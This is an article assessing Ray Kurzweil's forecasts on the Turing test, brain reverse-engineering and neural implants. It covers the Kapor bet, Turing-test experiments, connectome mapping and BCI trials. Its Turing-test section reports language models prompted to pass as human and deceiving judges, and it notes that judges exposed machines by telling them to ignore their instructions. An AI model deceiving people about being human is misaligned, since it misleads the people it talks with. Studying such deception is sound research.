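The result of the ranking test depends partly on luck. If a computer were so humanlike that the judges could only guess, it would rank in the top two of four about half the time, or slightly more because ties count in its favour, so it could easily fail a single trial. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

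The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, whether through an external computer or a neural implant. If Kurzweil's forecasts about implants had come true on time, this clause might have made it harder to find judges.

Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014, news reports said that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy, had passed it. Kurzweil tried the chatbot, found it lacking and posted the transcript. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

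The bet appeared unsettled in April 2026, when its official page, Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), showed no winner. Either man can call for a session before 2029 if he raises the money for it. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the bet to forecasters on the website Metaculus. In October 2025, they gave a computer an 85% chance of passing under the bet's rules before 2030.

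### What the experiments found

The most thorough experiments so far are much shorter than the bet requires. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time, then pick the human. Judges who can't tell them apart should pick the machine half the time. The first two studies, one with 126 undergraduates and the other with 158 workers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, allowed five minutes per game. A third study, with 205 Prolific workers, allowed fifteen minutes.

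Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, more often than they picked the real people, when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. When it was instructed only to convince the judge that it was human, the rate fell to 36%. The rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 fell from 56% to 38% with the same change in instructions.

A result near 50% could also mean that the judges weren't trying. To check for this, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. Judges identified it as a machine about four times in five, which is good evidence that they could spot a poor imitation.

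| Experiment | Time | Machine | Judgements | Share picking the machine as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | Up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 with persona | 254 | 73% |
| | | Llama 3.1 with persona | 247 | 56% |
| | | ELIZA | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen, third study | 15 minutes | GPT-5 with persona | 150 | 59% |
| | | Llama 3.1 with persona | 151 | 56% |
| | | ELIZA | 95 | 17% |
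| Finnish test | 30 to 100 minutes | ChatGPT 5.2 | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |
| Imitation of a particular person | Up to 10 minutes | System using that person's messages | 20 | 35% |

It is unclear whether these models would pass a two-hour test. Jones and Bergen tested only one language model, Llama, in both five-minute and fifteen-minute games. Prolific workers judged it to be the human in 65% of the shorter games and 56% of the longer ones, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. The judges were ordinary people who mostly made small talk, and only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the machine to ignore its instructions, and the judges in the bet could well try both.

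A Finnish experiment used a test closer in length to the one in the bet. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because its training data contain much less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from formal Finnish. They also had the model write its own role instructions, to answer the complaint that models pass because of the researchers' prompts. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 mistook the machine for the human and 3 were undecided.

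Language misled the judges most. Many took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a person, but when they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. The games lasted up to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average, and 36 judges are too few to rule out a moderate ability to detect the machine.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had a machine imitate someone the judges knew, which the bet's rules avoid. They built a system around ten years of one author's private messages and had it compete with the author to convince friends and colleagues that it was the real one. The judges chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the machine competed against friends imitating the author and won seven. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, so the experiment can't show whether friends can tell the machine from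 the author.

### Which human level?

By the ordinary standard, then, machines passed the Turing test several years before Kurzweil's deadline. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen goes further. In the description of his lecture in the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute's *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*, he argues that, by reasonable standards including Turing's, the problem of creating artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person, has been solved. Besides the Turing test, he cites gold-medal performance at international mathematics competitions, PhD-level problems solved in several fields, and help with frontier research. He acknowledges that many experts disagree, which he attributes to a mixture of concepts, emotions and commercial interests.

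Chen's examples are strong evidence against the old objection that language models only sound intelligent. Slang can help a chatbot convince a judge that it is human, but it doesn't help with a difficult proof. Chen's examples also fit Kurzweil's expectation that AI would be well ahead of most people in some fields by the time it could pass for a person.

But AI has not yet been shown to meet stricter standards, such as passing as human in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues correctly told people from machines 73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Another stricter standard is a long test by informed judges actively trying to expose the machine. Metaculus forecasters expected the first pass around May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

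Kurzweil sometimes set an even higher standard. In 2005 he wrote of machines that would match "the range and subtlety of human intelligence", and of hardware and software able to "fully emulate" it. A text conversation tests only part of that range. Jones and Bergen suggest that their experiment measures how humanlike a system seems, which depends only partly on intelligence. Some judges took ignorance as a sign that they were talking to a human, and they were often right.

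Under the rules used here, the forecast that computers will pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s is not yet due, but the early evidence strongly favours it. The claim is already true for a short test with lay judges and remains open for the test Kurzweil agreed on with Kapor. The broader forecast of software that recreates human intelligence is also not yet due, and is harder to score because Kurzweil gave no test for it other than Turing's.

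### Was Kurzweil early and right?

Kurzweil has kept to his 2029 forecast since 1999, when, he recalls, many observers thought a machine would never pass the Turing test. Kapor was willing to bet against him in 2002, and critics of his 2005 book called his timeline too optimistic or the Singularity impossible. This shows that the forecast was controversial, but most of the evidence is Kurzweil's own recollection of his opponents, and it doesn't establish what a typical AI researcher expected in 1999 or 2005.

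Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined prediction for human-level machine intelligence was around 2060. While he was writing early drafts of his 2024 book, the consensus on Metaculus moved between the 2040s and the 2050s. By May 2022 it had reached 2029, and it later fell as low as 2026, three years earlier than Kurzweil's own prediction.

These comparisons make Kurzweil look a little better than he should, because surveys of experts usually ask when machines will be able to do most or all human work, which is a much higher standard than passing for human in a chat. An expert who answered 2060 in a 2018 survey could, without contradiction, have expected a machine to pass the Turing test decades before 2060.

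Kurzweil also cites an example of expert caution. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an AI researcher at MIT, estimated that machines were at least two decades away from describing the content of an image. The next month, Google presented a system that could do it. Kurzweil chose this example because it supports him, so it shows only that a well-informed expert could be far too cautious.

Even with these reservations, 2029 looks like a very good forecast. Kurzweil made a specific prediction thirty years ahead, and machines were holding humanlike conversations before the deadline. He deserves less credit for his reasoning. The hardware price he expected for 2020 was wrong by a factor of 50 or more. He also expected the crucial methods to come from the brain, but the systems that passed were language models trained on text.

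## AI built from knowledge of the brain

The research that led to language models borrowed a simple idea from neuroscience in the 1940s and then relied mostly on mathematics, engineering and growing numbers of chips. Brain mapping has advanced far more slowly than Kurzweil forecast. By December 2026, researchers had mapped the entire central nervous system of a fruit fly, but less than a millionth of a human brain in comparable detail.

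### The forecast, step by step

By 2005, Kurzweil thought that informed observers had largely accepted his hardware forecasts and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms. He answered that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that better scans would lead to models of each brain region, and that those models would provide new techniques for AI. On the question-and-answer page for his 2005 book, he called the mid-2020s a conservative date for completing the models. He counted the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons, among the regions already modelled. He expected the new techniques to let machines match people at tasks people still did better, such as recognising patterns. Later, he predicted, nanobots would scan a person's brain from the inside in enough detail to make a backup.

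Asked whether engineers would simply copy a brain into a supercomputer, Kurzweil replied that the main result would be an understanding of the brain's methods and a larger toolkit for building AI. He had described copying as a separate possibility in a contribution to *Information Technology Symposium* (2000). Engineers could recreate a detailed scan in a computer if they understood the local processes, even without understanding how the whole brain produces thought. He expected that a copy of his own brain made in 2035 would act like Ray Kurzweil. The absence of the brain models counts against him, but the absence of uploaded people in 2026 does not, because that forecast has nine years left to run.

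### The pattern recogniser theory

In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), Kurzweil proposed a theory of the neocortex without waiting for the scans. He argued that it consists of many copies of one small circuit, each of which learns to recognise a pattern. In the interview with O'Keefe, he estimated that the circuit has roughly 100 neurons and that there are about 300 million copies. He acknowledged that many neuroscientists disagree and expect different regions to run different algorithms.

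The recognisers form a hierarchy. In reading, the lowest ones detect the strokes of a letter, the next level detects letters, and the level above that detects words. Signals also travel downwards. If a smudge hides one letter of a familiar word, the word recogniser can signal the expected letter to the level below.

Kurzweil's figures imply 30 billion neurons in the neocortex. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of brain mapping and simulation, gives about 16 billion for the whole cerebral cortex. The discrepancy suggests that he had not derived the modules from a count of real circuits, but it doesn't refute the theory.

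He also proposed building a digital neocortex with hierarchical hidden Markov models, which use statistics to infer an unseen sequence of causes from what can be observed, and genetic algorithms, which improve a design by varying it and keeping the best versions. He had used both successfully in speech recognition. He was much less impressed by neural networks. The autumn the book came out, a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and started the boom that led to today's AI.

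Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist who reviewed Kurzweil's book, objected that nobody could test the theory, and summarised the plan as building something that can learn and then giving it things to learn. He meant this as a put-down, but it is a fair description of how engineers later made language models. The psychologist Gary Marcus wanted to see a working model, and said that programs built on similar principles had often performed poorly. Kurzweil was right that a single learning method, repeated many times, could go a long way, but he chose the wrong one, and the method that worked did not depend on his account of the neocortex.

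### How engineers build language models

The basic unit of a language model is an artificial neuron. In the simplest version, it multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a unit of this kind in 1943 as a simplified model of a nerve cell, so the idea did draw on neuroscience. But Kurzweil writes in his 2024 book that the early networks were very abstract, because the method came before any detailed understanding of how biological networks are organised.

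Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, a network with a single layer of such neurons, could read printed letters. Kurzweil tried it in 1964. It could still identify a letter when he covered part of it, but failed when he changed the size or font. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks have strict limits. A standard example of a function they can't compute is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. A neuron with weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *t* would have to stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* can't be negative. It would also have to turn on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each be greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than *t*, so the neuron wrongly turns on when both inputs are on.

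A second layer solves the problem. Rosenblatt told Kurzweil in 1964 that more layers would help, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. Engineers also needed a way to train the extra layers. Backpropagation, which became popular in the 1980s, gave them one. It measures the error in the network's output, then works backwards through the layers, using calculus to find how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Training then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether the brain does anything similar.

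In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. They were working on machine translation and wanted a network that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel, which suits graphics chips. For each word, a transformer calculates how relevant the other words are and takes a weighted average of the information they carry. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", this lets the network connect "it" with "ball". The researchers called the mechanism attention but took little from psychology beyond the name.

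Engineers then train the transformer to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next, so a probability of 0.9 results in a penalty of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 results in about 2.3. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, over trillions of words.

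The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a useful assistant. Engineers next train it on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that receives a high score. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

| Step | Origin | Debt to neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neurons | Simplified model of a nerve cell, 1943 | Large |
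| Backpropagation | Calculus | Small, though psychologists interested in the mind helped to popularise it |
| Transformer | Machine translation, 2017 | Almost none |
| Text prediction | Statistics and information theory | Almost none |
| Further training | Written examples, human ratings and reinforcement learning | Indirect, through psychologists' experiments on how animals learn |

None of these steps used a brain scan. Kurzweil himself attributes the success of neural networks to cheaper hardware. He calculates that the price-performance of computing improved about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, which made networks with many layers practical. He also writes that such networks have the advantage of letting people "solve problems without understanding them". This is a good explanation, and it doesn't require the brain scans and brain models in his 2005 forecast. It attributes to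 the law of accelerating returns some of the progress he had expected from brain scanning.

### How much of the brain researchers have mapped

A connectome is a map of neurons and the connections between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a stage called proofreading.

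The first complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain appeared in 2024, after 33 person-years of proofreading. It came from a female and left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Scientific Frontline's *Complete Fruit Fly Connectome Mapped* (2026) reports that a team led from Harvard and Princeton added the cord in June 2026. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published in September, maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* puts the labour for the male connectome at 44 person-years.

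In the table below, the figures for the male fly come from Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain*, and the rest come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Tissue | Published | Neurons | Connections | Share of the brain | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female fly, brain | 2024 | About 140,000 | Over 50 million | All | Complete |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | Over 166,000 | 125 million | All | Complete |
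| Mouse, visual cortex (the MICrONS project) | 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million | 0.2% | A small fraction |
| Human, temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | 150 million | 0.00007% | 104 cells at first release |

The mouse and human samples are each about one cubic millimetre. Experts needed over three and a half hours to correct each human neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take around 150 million working years. Better software is quickly reducing this work, but storing the images would also be a problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain would take up at least two zettabytes, more than a million times as much as those of the human sample.

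A connectome shows the wiring of a dead brain. Kurzweil also expected scanners to show living brains at work, and progress on this has been even slower. In 2025 researchers could record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but only hundreds in a person. Nobody had yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while distinguishing individual cells, even in a worm with 302 neurons.

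These figures allow a rough test of the claim that scanning improves twofold each year. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the survey's findings, puts the growth in data collection at about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, or one doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, the improvement over the two decades from 2005 would be 25-fold, compared with a millionfold from yearly doubling. The full survey estimates faster growth in recording neural activity, about a hundredfold since 2008, but that is still only one doubling every two and a half years. Neither figure measures exactly what Kurzweil meant by resolution, but the gap is too large to be explained by the choice of measure.

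This is partly because brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can make out single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think no foreseeable technology will record every neuron in a mouse at once, except possibly "neural dust", a speculative system of tiny wireless sensors spread through the tissue. Kurzweil's nanobots are a similar idea. He may well have been right that a complete recording has to come from inside the brain, but then the timing problem in his 1999 essay still applies, because the nanobots would arrive too late.

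### From a map to a working model

Even a perfect map of a brain's wiring would not be enough to model the brain. A connectome gives the number of connections between two neurons, but Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, points out that it leaves out how strong each connection is, how long signals take to cross it and how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but the best simulations still reproduce only some of its basic behaviours.

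The most encouraging result is a 2024 simulation by Philip Shiu and colleagues of over 127,000 neurons from the connectome of a female fly. Every simulated neuron had the same properties. The strength of each connection depended only on the number of synapses, whether the sending neuron excites or inhibits others, and one constant for the whole brain. The team set that constant using a known feeding circuit. The model's predictions matched experiments on real flies in 91% of 164 tests, most of them about feeding and grooming. That is surprisingly good for such a crude model, and it supports Kurzweil's belief that wiring can reveal how a brain works.

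The model has serious gaps, though. Its neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most effects of chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave. Flies are also an easy case. Mineault notes that their brains differ little between individuals and that wiring determines much of their behavior, while much more depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated fly body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes the virtual insect stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Eon called the result the first whole-brain emulation to produce several behaviours in a body. But The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the company had published code for the brain model, which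 was based on the 2024 work, but not for its link to the body. Without that code, outsiders can't tell how much of the behaviour comes from the fly's wiring.

The release of the male connectome prompted many similar demonstrations, including flies that appeared to play video games. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with public code did not run a complete loop from the senses to movement. One fly played the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said it had overlearned a single track and could not play others. Some projects added a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and that network could do the task largely without the connectome.

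Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That looks very optimistic, since nobody has mapped one. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. Newer software should greatly reduce the proofreading cost, but the imaging alone would take 20 electron microscopes about five years.

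The largest attempts to model mammalian brains began long before these maps existed. In 2005 Kurzweil pointed to an IBM simulation of 10,000 cortical neurons, which started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. By 2012 the project was aiming to simulate a full brain by 2023. Its most important recent model covers part of a rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons (about 2% of those in a rat's brain) and 14.2 billion synapses.

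Blue Brain had no connectome, so the team placed neurons according to measured densities, connected those whose branches passed close to one another, and removed connections until the totals looked plausible. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this produces a brain realistic only "in the statistical sense". The simulated activity resembles recordings from animals, but many different settings can produce similar activity, so the resemblance doesn't show that the model works like a rat's cortex.

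The European Union pursued related goals through the Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over ten years. The project produced useful tools and data but no working simulation of a human brain.

Kurzweil could cite one model as covering "all of the brain". The Digital Twin Brain, a Chinese project, simulates 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain, on about 14,000 graphics chips. It runs 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its activity correlates at about 0.75 with brain scans across the cortex, and it predicted with moderate success how participants would rate emotional images, but its designers tuned it to match such scans. They also took its wiring from scans that divide the brain into blocks three millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and filled in the individual connections by probability. The model can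 therefore help test ideas about activity in large regions, but it can't show how the circuits inside a block recognise a face or understand a sentence, which is what an AI engineer would want to learn from it.

### The case for Kurzweil

A defender of Kurzweil could say that engineers did take their methods from the brain, though earlier and more loosely than he expected. Artificial neurons began as a model of real ones, and image recognition drew even more on the brain. In the late 1950s and 1960s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats and found that some respond to edges at a particular angle, while others respond to the same edge across a range of positions. Kunihiko Fukushima modeled a neural network on these two kinds of cells in 1980, and the network that won the contest in 2012 used a refined version of the same design.

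Kurzweil could also point out that trained networks end up resembling brains in some respects. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings from people who were reading or listening to language. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict the brain's responses better. On some of the recordings, the best models predicted the responses nearly as well as the noise in the data allowed. Kurzweil may have this resemblance in mind when he writes in the 2024 book that deep learning is "re-creating the powers of the neocortex".

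These are good arguments that brains and neural networks have something in common, but they don't show that his forecast was right. Hubel and Wiesel worked with electrodes, one cell at a time, decades before the scanners he was counting on. Engineers had finished building the language models before anyone compared them with a brain, so the match can't have guided their design. The match is also hard to interpret, because some of the models in the 2021 comparison predicted brain responses fairly well even before training, when their weights were still random. The claim about re-creating the *powers* of the neocortex is also weaker than his 2005 claim, which was about its methods.

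Researchers have also found resemblances to the brain in reinforcement learning. In the 1990s neuroscientists realised that dopamine neurons in monkeys signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. Computer scientists already had an algorithm based on the same quantity, and here too the algorithm helped to explain the brain.

AI now contributes far more to neuroscience than neuroscience contributes to AI, although Kurzweil expected brain models to make AI possible. Neural-network software traces the neurons in connectomes, and the fly maps would have taken many times the labour without it. One of the best models of the mouse's visual cortex is also a neural network. Wang and colleagues trained it in 2025 on recordings from eight mice, and it can predict how individual neurons will respond to new videos.

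Brain maps may still improve AI. In Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, Carlos Ribeiro, whose team contributed to the male connectome, says the fly's wiring "could suggest principles" for more efficient artificial systems. The idea is plausible because a fly does a great deal with very little energy. But in September 2026 this was still a hope, whereas Kurzweil had expected engineers to have the methods of the entire human brain by then.

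### Verdicts on the route

Three of the forecasts due by December 2026 concern knowledge of the brain. The easiest to meet was "significant progress" by 2019 in reverse-engineering the brain from scans. By then, researchers had imaged a whole fly brain in enough detail to see its synapses and had worked out a few of its circuits, including a ring of neurons that acts as a compass. They had not worked out from a scan how any region of the human brain works. The forecast was partly met, on a generous reading of "significant".

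The second forecast was the ability to scan the entire human brain by 2025. Hospital scanners could already image whole brains in 1999, so Kurzweil must have meant much finer detail, and the largest volume scanned at the level of individual connections is one cubic millimetre. This forecast was too early, as was the third, "effective models for all of the brain" by the mid-2020s. Both probably missed by a wide margin. According to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, emulating a human brain is likely a few decades away.

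Kurzweil's forecast that AI would come from models of the brain was also wrong. If AI reaches human level by the end of 2029, as he predicted, that prediction should be judged "met by another route". That verdict already applies to short Turing tests with ordinary judges.

The failure to build AI from knowledge of the brain matters more for the merger than for AI. Engineers could build a language model without knowing how the neocortex stores a memory or represents an idea, but adding artificial layers to a person's neocortex will require at least some of that knowledge, because the new layers have to exchange signals with the old ones. Kurzweil expected this knowledge to exist before human-level AI did. Now the engineers of brain interfaces will have to acquire it themselves, perhaps with the help of AI.

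## Neural implants

Engineers have built useful brain-computer interfaces without the understanding of the brain that Kurzweil expected them to have by now. Their implants record the commands that a paralysed person's brain still sends to the muscles, and software matches each pattern of activity to an attempted movement or sound. People with these devices can type, speak through a computer, and steer a cursor about as fast as a healthy person with a mouse. But each trial of long-term implants has at most a few dozen participants, and no company sells an implant that improves a healthy person's memory or reasoning.

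### From brain signal to cursor

A neuron signals by firing spikes, voltage pulses that each last about a thousandth of a second. An electrode within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of a neuron can pick up its spikes. In the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls voluntary movement, neurons fire in different patterns for different movements. They keep doing so years after an injury or disease has cut the brain off from the muscles, so a person who tries to move a paralysed hand still produces a usable signal.

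The implant's electronics amplify the signal from each electrode, filter out slower activity and count the spikes in short intervals, often about 20 thousandths of a second. A program called a decoder converts the counts into an output. In the simplest kind, the cursor's horizontal speed is a weighted sum:

speed = b + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of spikes on the first electrode, w₁ is that electrode's weight, and b is a constant. A second sum gives the vertical speed. If an electrode sits near a neuron that fires more when the participant tries to move right, its weight in the horizontal sum is positive. Engineers find the weights by asking the participant to imagine following a moving target, then comparing the spike counts with the target's direction. Newer decoders usually replace the sum with a neural network, but engineers still train them on examples of brain activity paired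 with the intended action.

A decoder gets worse over time because electrodes shift slightly and the brain's activity changes. Participants in the trials of Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded in 2016, spent about 55 minutes a week recalibrating theirs. Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) describes how the company cut this to about ten minutes a week for some of them. Its engineers first trained a network on 50,000 hours of recordings that weren't labelled with what the person had been trying to do, much as developers train language models on unlabelled text. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

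### In the brain, on it, or in a vein

BCIs differ most in where surgeons put the electrodes. Electrodes inside the cortex can record single neurons, but inserting them damages some tissue, and scarring can weaken the signal later. Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a surgical robot inserts into the motor cortex, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*.

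Electrodes on the brain's surface do less harm, but each mostly records the combined activity of many neurons. Precision Neuroscience, an American company, makes a thin film with up to 1,024 electrodes 0.4 millimetres apart. Precision Neuroscience (2026) reported that recordings from 70 patients were detailed enough to distinguish the areas for individual fingers. NEO, a Chinese implant made by Neuracle, stays outside the dura, the tough membrane around the brain. It has only eight sensors (Arora, 2026).

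Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes, reaches the brain through the jugular vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026) gives the average bandwidth of its signal as 233 hertz, stable over twelve months. That is enough to follow the rhythms of large groups of neurons, but too low to show individual spikes clearly, because they are so brief. The Stentrode can therefore detect that someone is trying to move, but is poorly suited to decoding speech.

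All of these devices read from the brain. Cochlear implants, retinal implants and deep brain stimulators write to it, using small currents to make nearby neurons fire. Kurzweil's merger needs both, since a person would have to send questions to the machine and receive its output. A few implants already do both. One, from the German company CorTec, stimulated a stroke patient's brain to aid recovery and also let the patient control a computer. CorTec's chief executive said in Alexander's *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that he knew of no earlier case of one implant doing both jobs in the same person.

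### The trials since 2004

BrainGate, a group of American universities and hospitals, began the first long-running trial in 2004. Its first participant, Matthew Nagle, was paralysed from the neck down. An array of about 100 electrodes in his motor cortex let him move a cursor, open e-mail and switch a television on and off. BrainGate implanted such arrays in 14 people between 2004 and 2021. Its researchers recorded 68 adverse events related to the devices, six of them serious, but no deaths, infections inside the skull or lasting increases in disability. This is a fairly good safety record for experimental brain surgery, though 14 people are too few to reveal rare complications.

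Neuralink implanted its first participant, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Within weeks, most of the threads had pulled back from his brain. According to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*, only 10–15% of his electrodes were working, compared with 39% in the second participant. Engineers recovered much of Arbaugh's lost performance by changing the software. The company then changed its procedure. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) reports better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants and no serious adverse events that the company attributes to the device.

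Published counts of Neuralink's participants differ because they come from different dates. The company had implanted its device in three people by February 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Expands Human Trials As 12 Patients Clock 15,000 Hours* gives seven for June and twelve for September of that year. Neuralink announced its 21st participant in January 2026, and some reports were still using that number in October. The newest count, more than 30, comes from Neuralink's announcement on 25 November 2026 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a trial called LINK for people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

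LINK is a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company uses to apply for permission to sell a device. That permission is still some way off. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains experimental and that the company has not said how many people LINK will enrol or how long the trial will take.

Synchron had hoped to reach this stage at about the same time. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reported that the company had raised $200 million for a pivotal trial that year. On 12 November, Synchron stopped enrolling patients for its second-generation device because of problems with the lead, the wire between the electrodes and the electronics. The company also had to lay off staff. Huxiu reports that Synchron found no safety problem and that the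 FDA had not asked for the pause. Ten people have the first-generation device, and one of them has had it for more than five years, so the method can last.

Paradromics, a Texas company, makes an implant with 421 fine electrodes that go into the cortex. In 2025 surgeons tested it for less than half an hour in a patient having epilepsy surgery, and later that year the FDA allowed a long-term trial of whether it can restore speech.

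| Device | Electrodes | Position | People | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainGate | About 100 per array | In the cortex | 14 by 2021, more since | Research trial |
| Neuralink N1 | 1,024 | In the cortex | More than 30 | Pivotal trial approved in the US |
| Synchron Stentrode | 16 | In a vein | 10 (first generation) | Enrolment paused |
| Precision Layer 7 | Up to 1,024 | On the brain's surface | More than 100 | Permanent version in development |
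| Neuracle NEO | 8 | On the dura | 36 before approval | On sale in China |

Precision's total is the largest, but its patients had the film in place only temporarily, many of them during an operation they needed anyway. The 70 patients in its study provided just over 180 hours of recordings combined. One BrainGate participant has used his implant for more than twenty times as long.

### How fast people can control a computer

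Researchers often measure cursor control in bits per second. A common formula is

bits per second = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds

where N is the number of targets on the screen. On a grid of 900 squares, each correct selection is worth about 9.8 bits, so a score of 10 means about one correct selection per second.

In 2017 three BrainGate participants scored between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second in cursor control. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that a healthy person with a mouse usually scores 8 to 10, that several Neuralink participants had reached this range by January 2026, and that one of them passed 10 in his first week. The company's record rose to 11.32 in October 2026. Chip.pl cautions that results from different laboratories are not directly comparable because their tasks and scoring methods differ. Even so, the rise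 from 3.7 to 11.32 in nine years is a real improvement, and it brings a paralysed person level with most computer users.

Typing has improved too. Some of Neuralink's participants reached 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers, with each movement assigned to a letter. In a BrainGate study, two participants typed on an ordinary keyboard layout by attempting to move each finger up, down or into a curl. The faster one typed 22 words a minute and got 1.6% of the words wrong, according to Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*. Calibration took as few as 30 sentences.

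Neuralink has also connected an implant to an AI agent. A man with ALS can think "Hey Neuralink" and state a task, and Musk's AI system Grok then operates the computer for him. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) describes a prototype that engineers tested in his home over 72 hours. This is not the merger Kurzweil forecast, even though it connects a brain to one of the most capable kinds of AI. The man gives instructions to a separate machine, as anyone can do by voice, and sees the result on a screen, without any of Grok's reasoning entering his brain.

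### Decoding speech

Speech decoding has progressed fastest. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, decoded attempted speech from a man who could not speak, using a vocabulary of 50 words. Two studies published in August 2023 reported much better results. A Stanford team in the BrainGate trial decoded the speech of a woman with ALS at 62 words a minute from a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The San Francisco team reached 78 words a minute with a woman paralysed by a stroke, and an animated face spoke the words for her. Both systems got about a quarter of the words wrong, which limits their usefulness, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts in a Man*.

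Researchers at the University of California, Davis, largely solved the accuracy problem for one man. Casey Harrell has ALS, and few people could understand his speech. Surgeons placed four arrays, with a total of 256 electrodes, in the part of his motor cortex that coordinates speech. When Harrell tries to say a sentence, a neural network estimates which speech sounds he is attempting. Software then generates the 100 most likely sentences and ranks them, partly by the probability a large language model assigns to each. *A Lost Voice Regained* explains that another program reads the top-ranked sentence aloud in a voice based on recordings from before his illness. The language model corrects many of the decoder's mistakes, so BCIs have benefited directly from advances in AI. It can do this only because ordinary sentences are predictable, and it does not increase the information coming from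 the brain.

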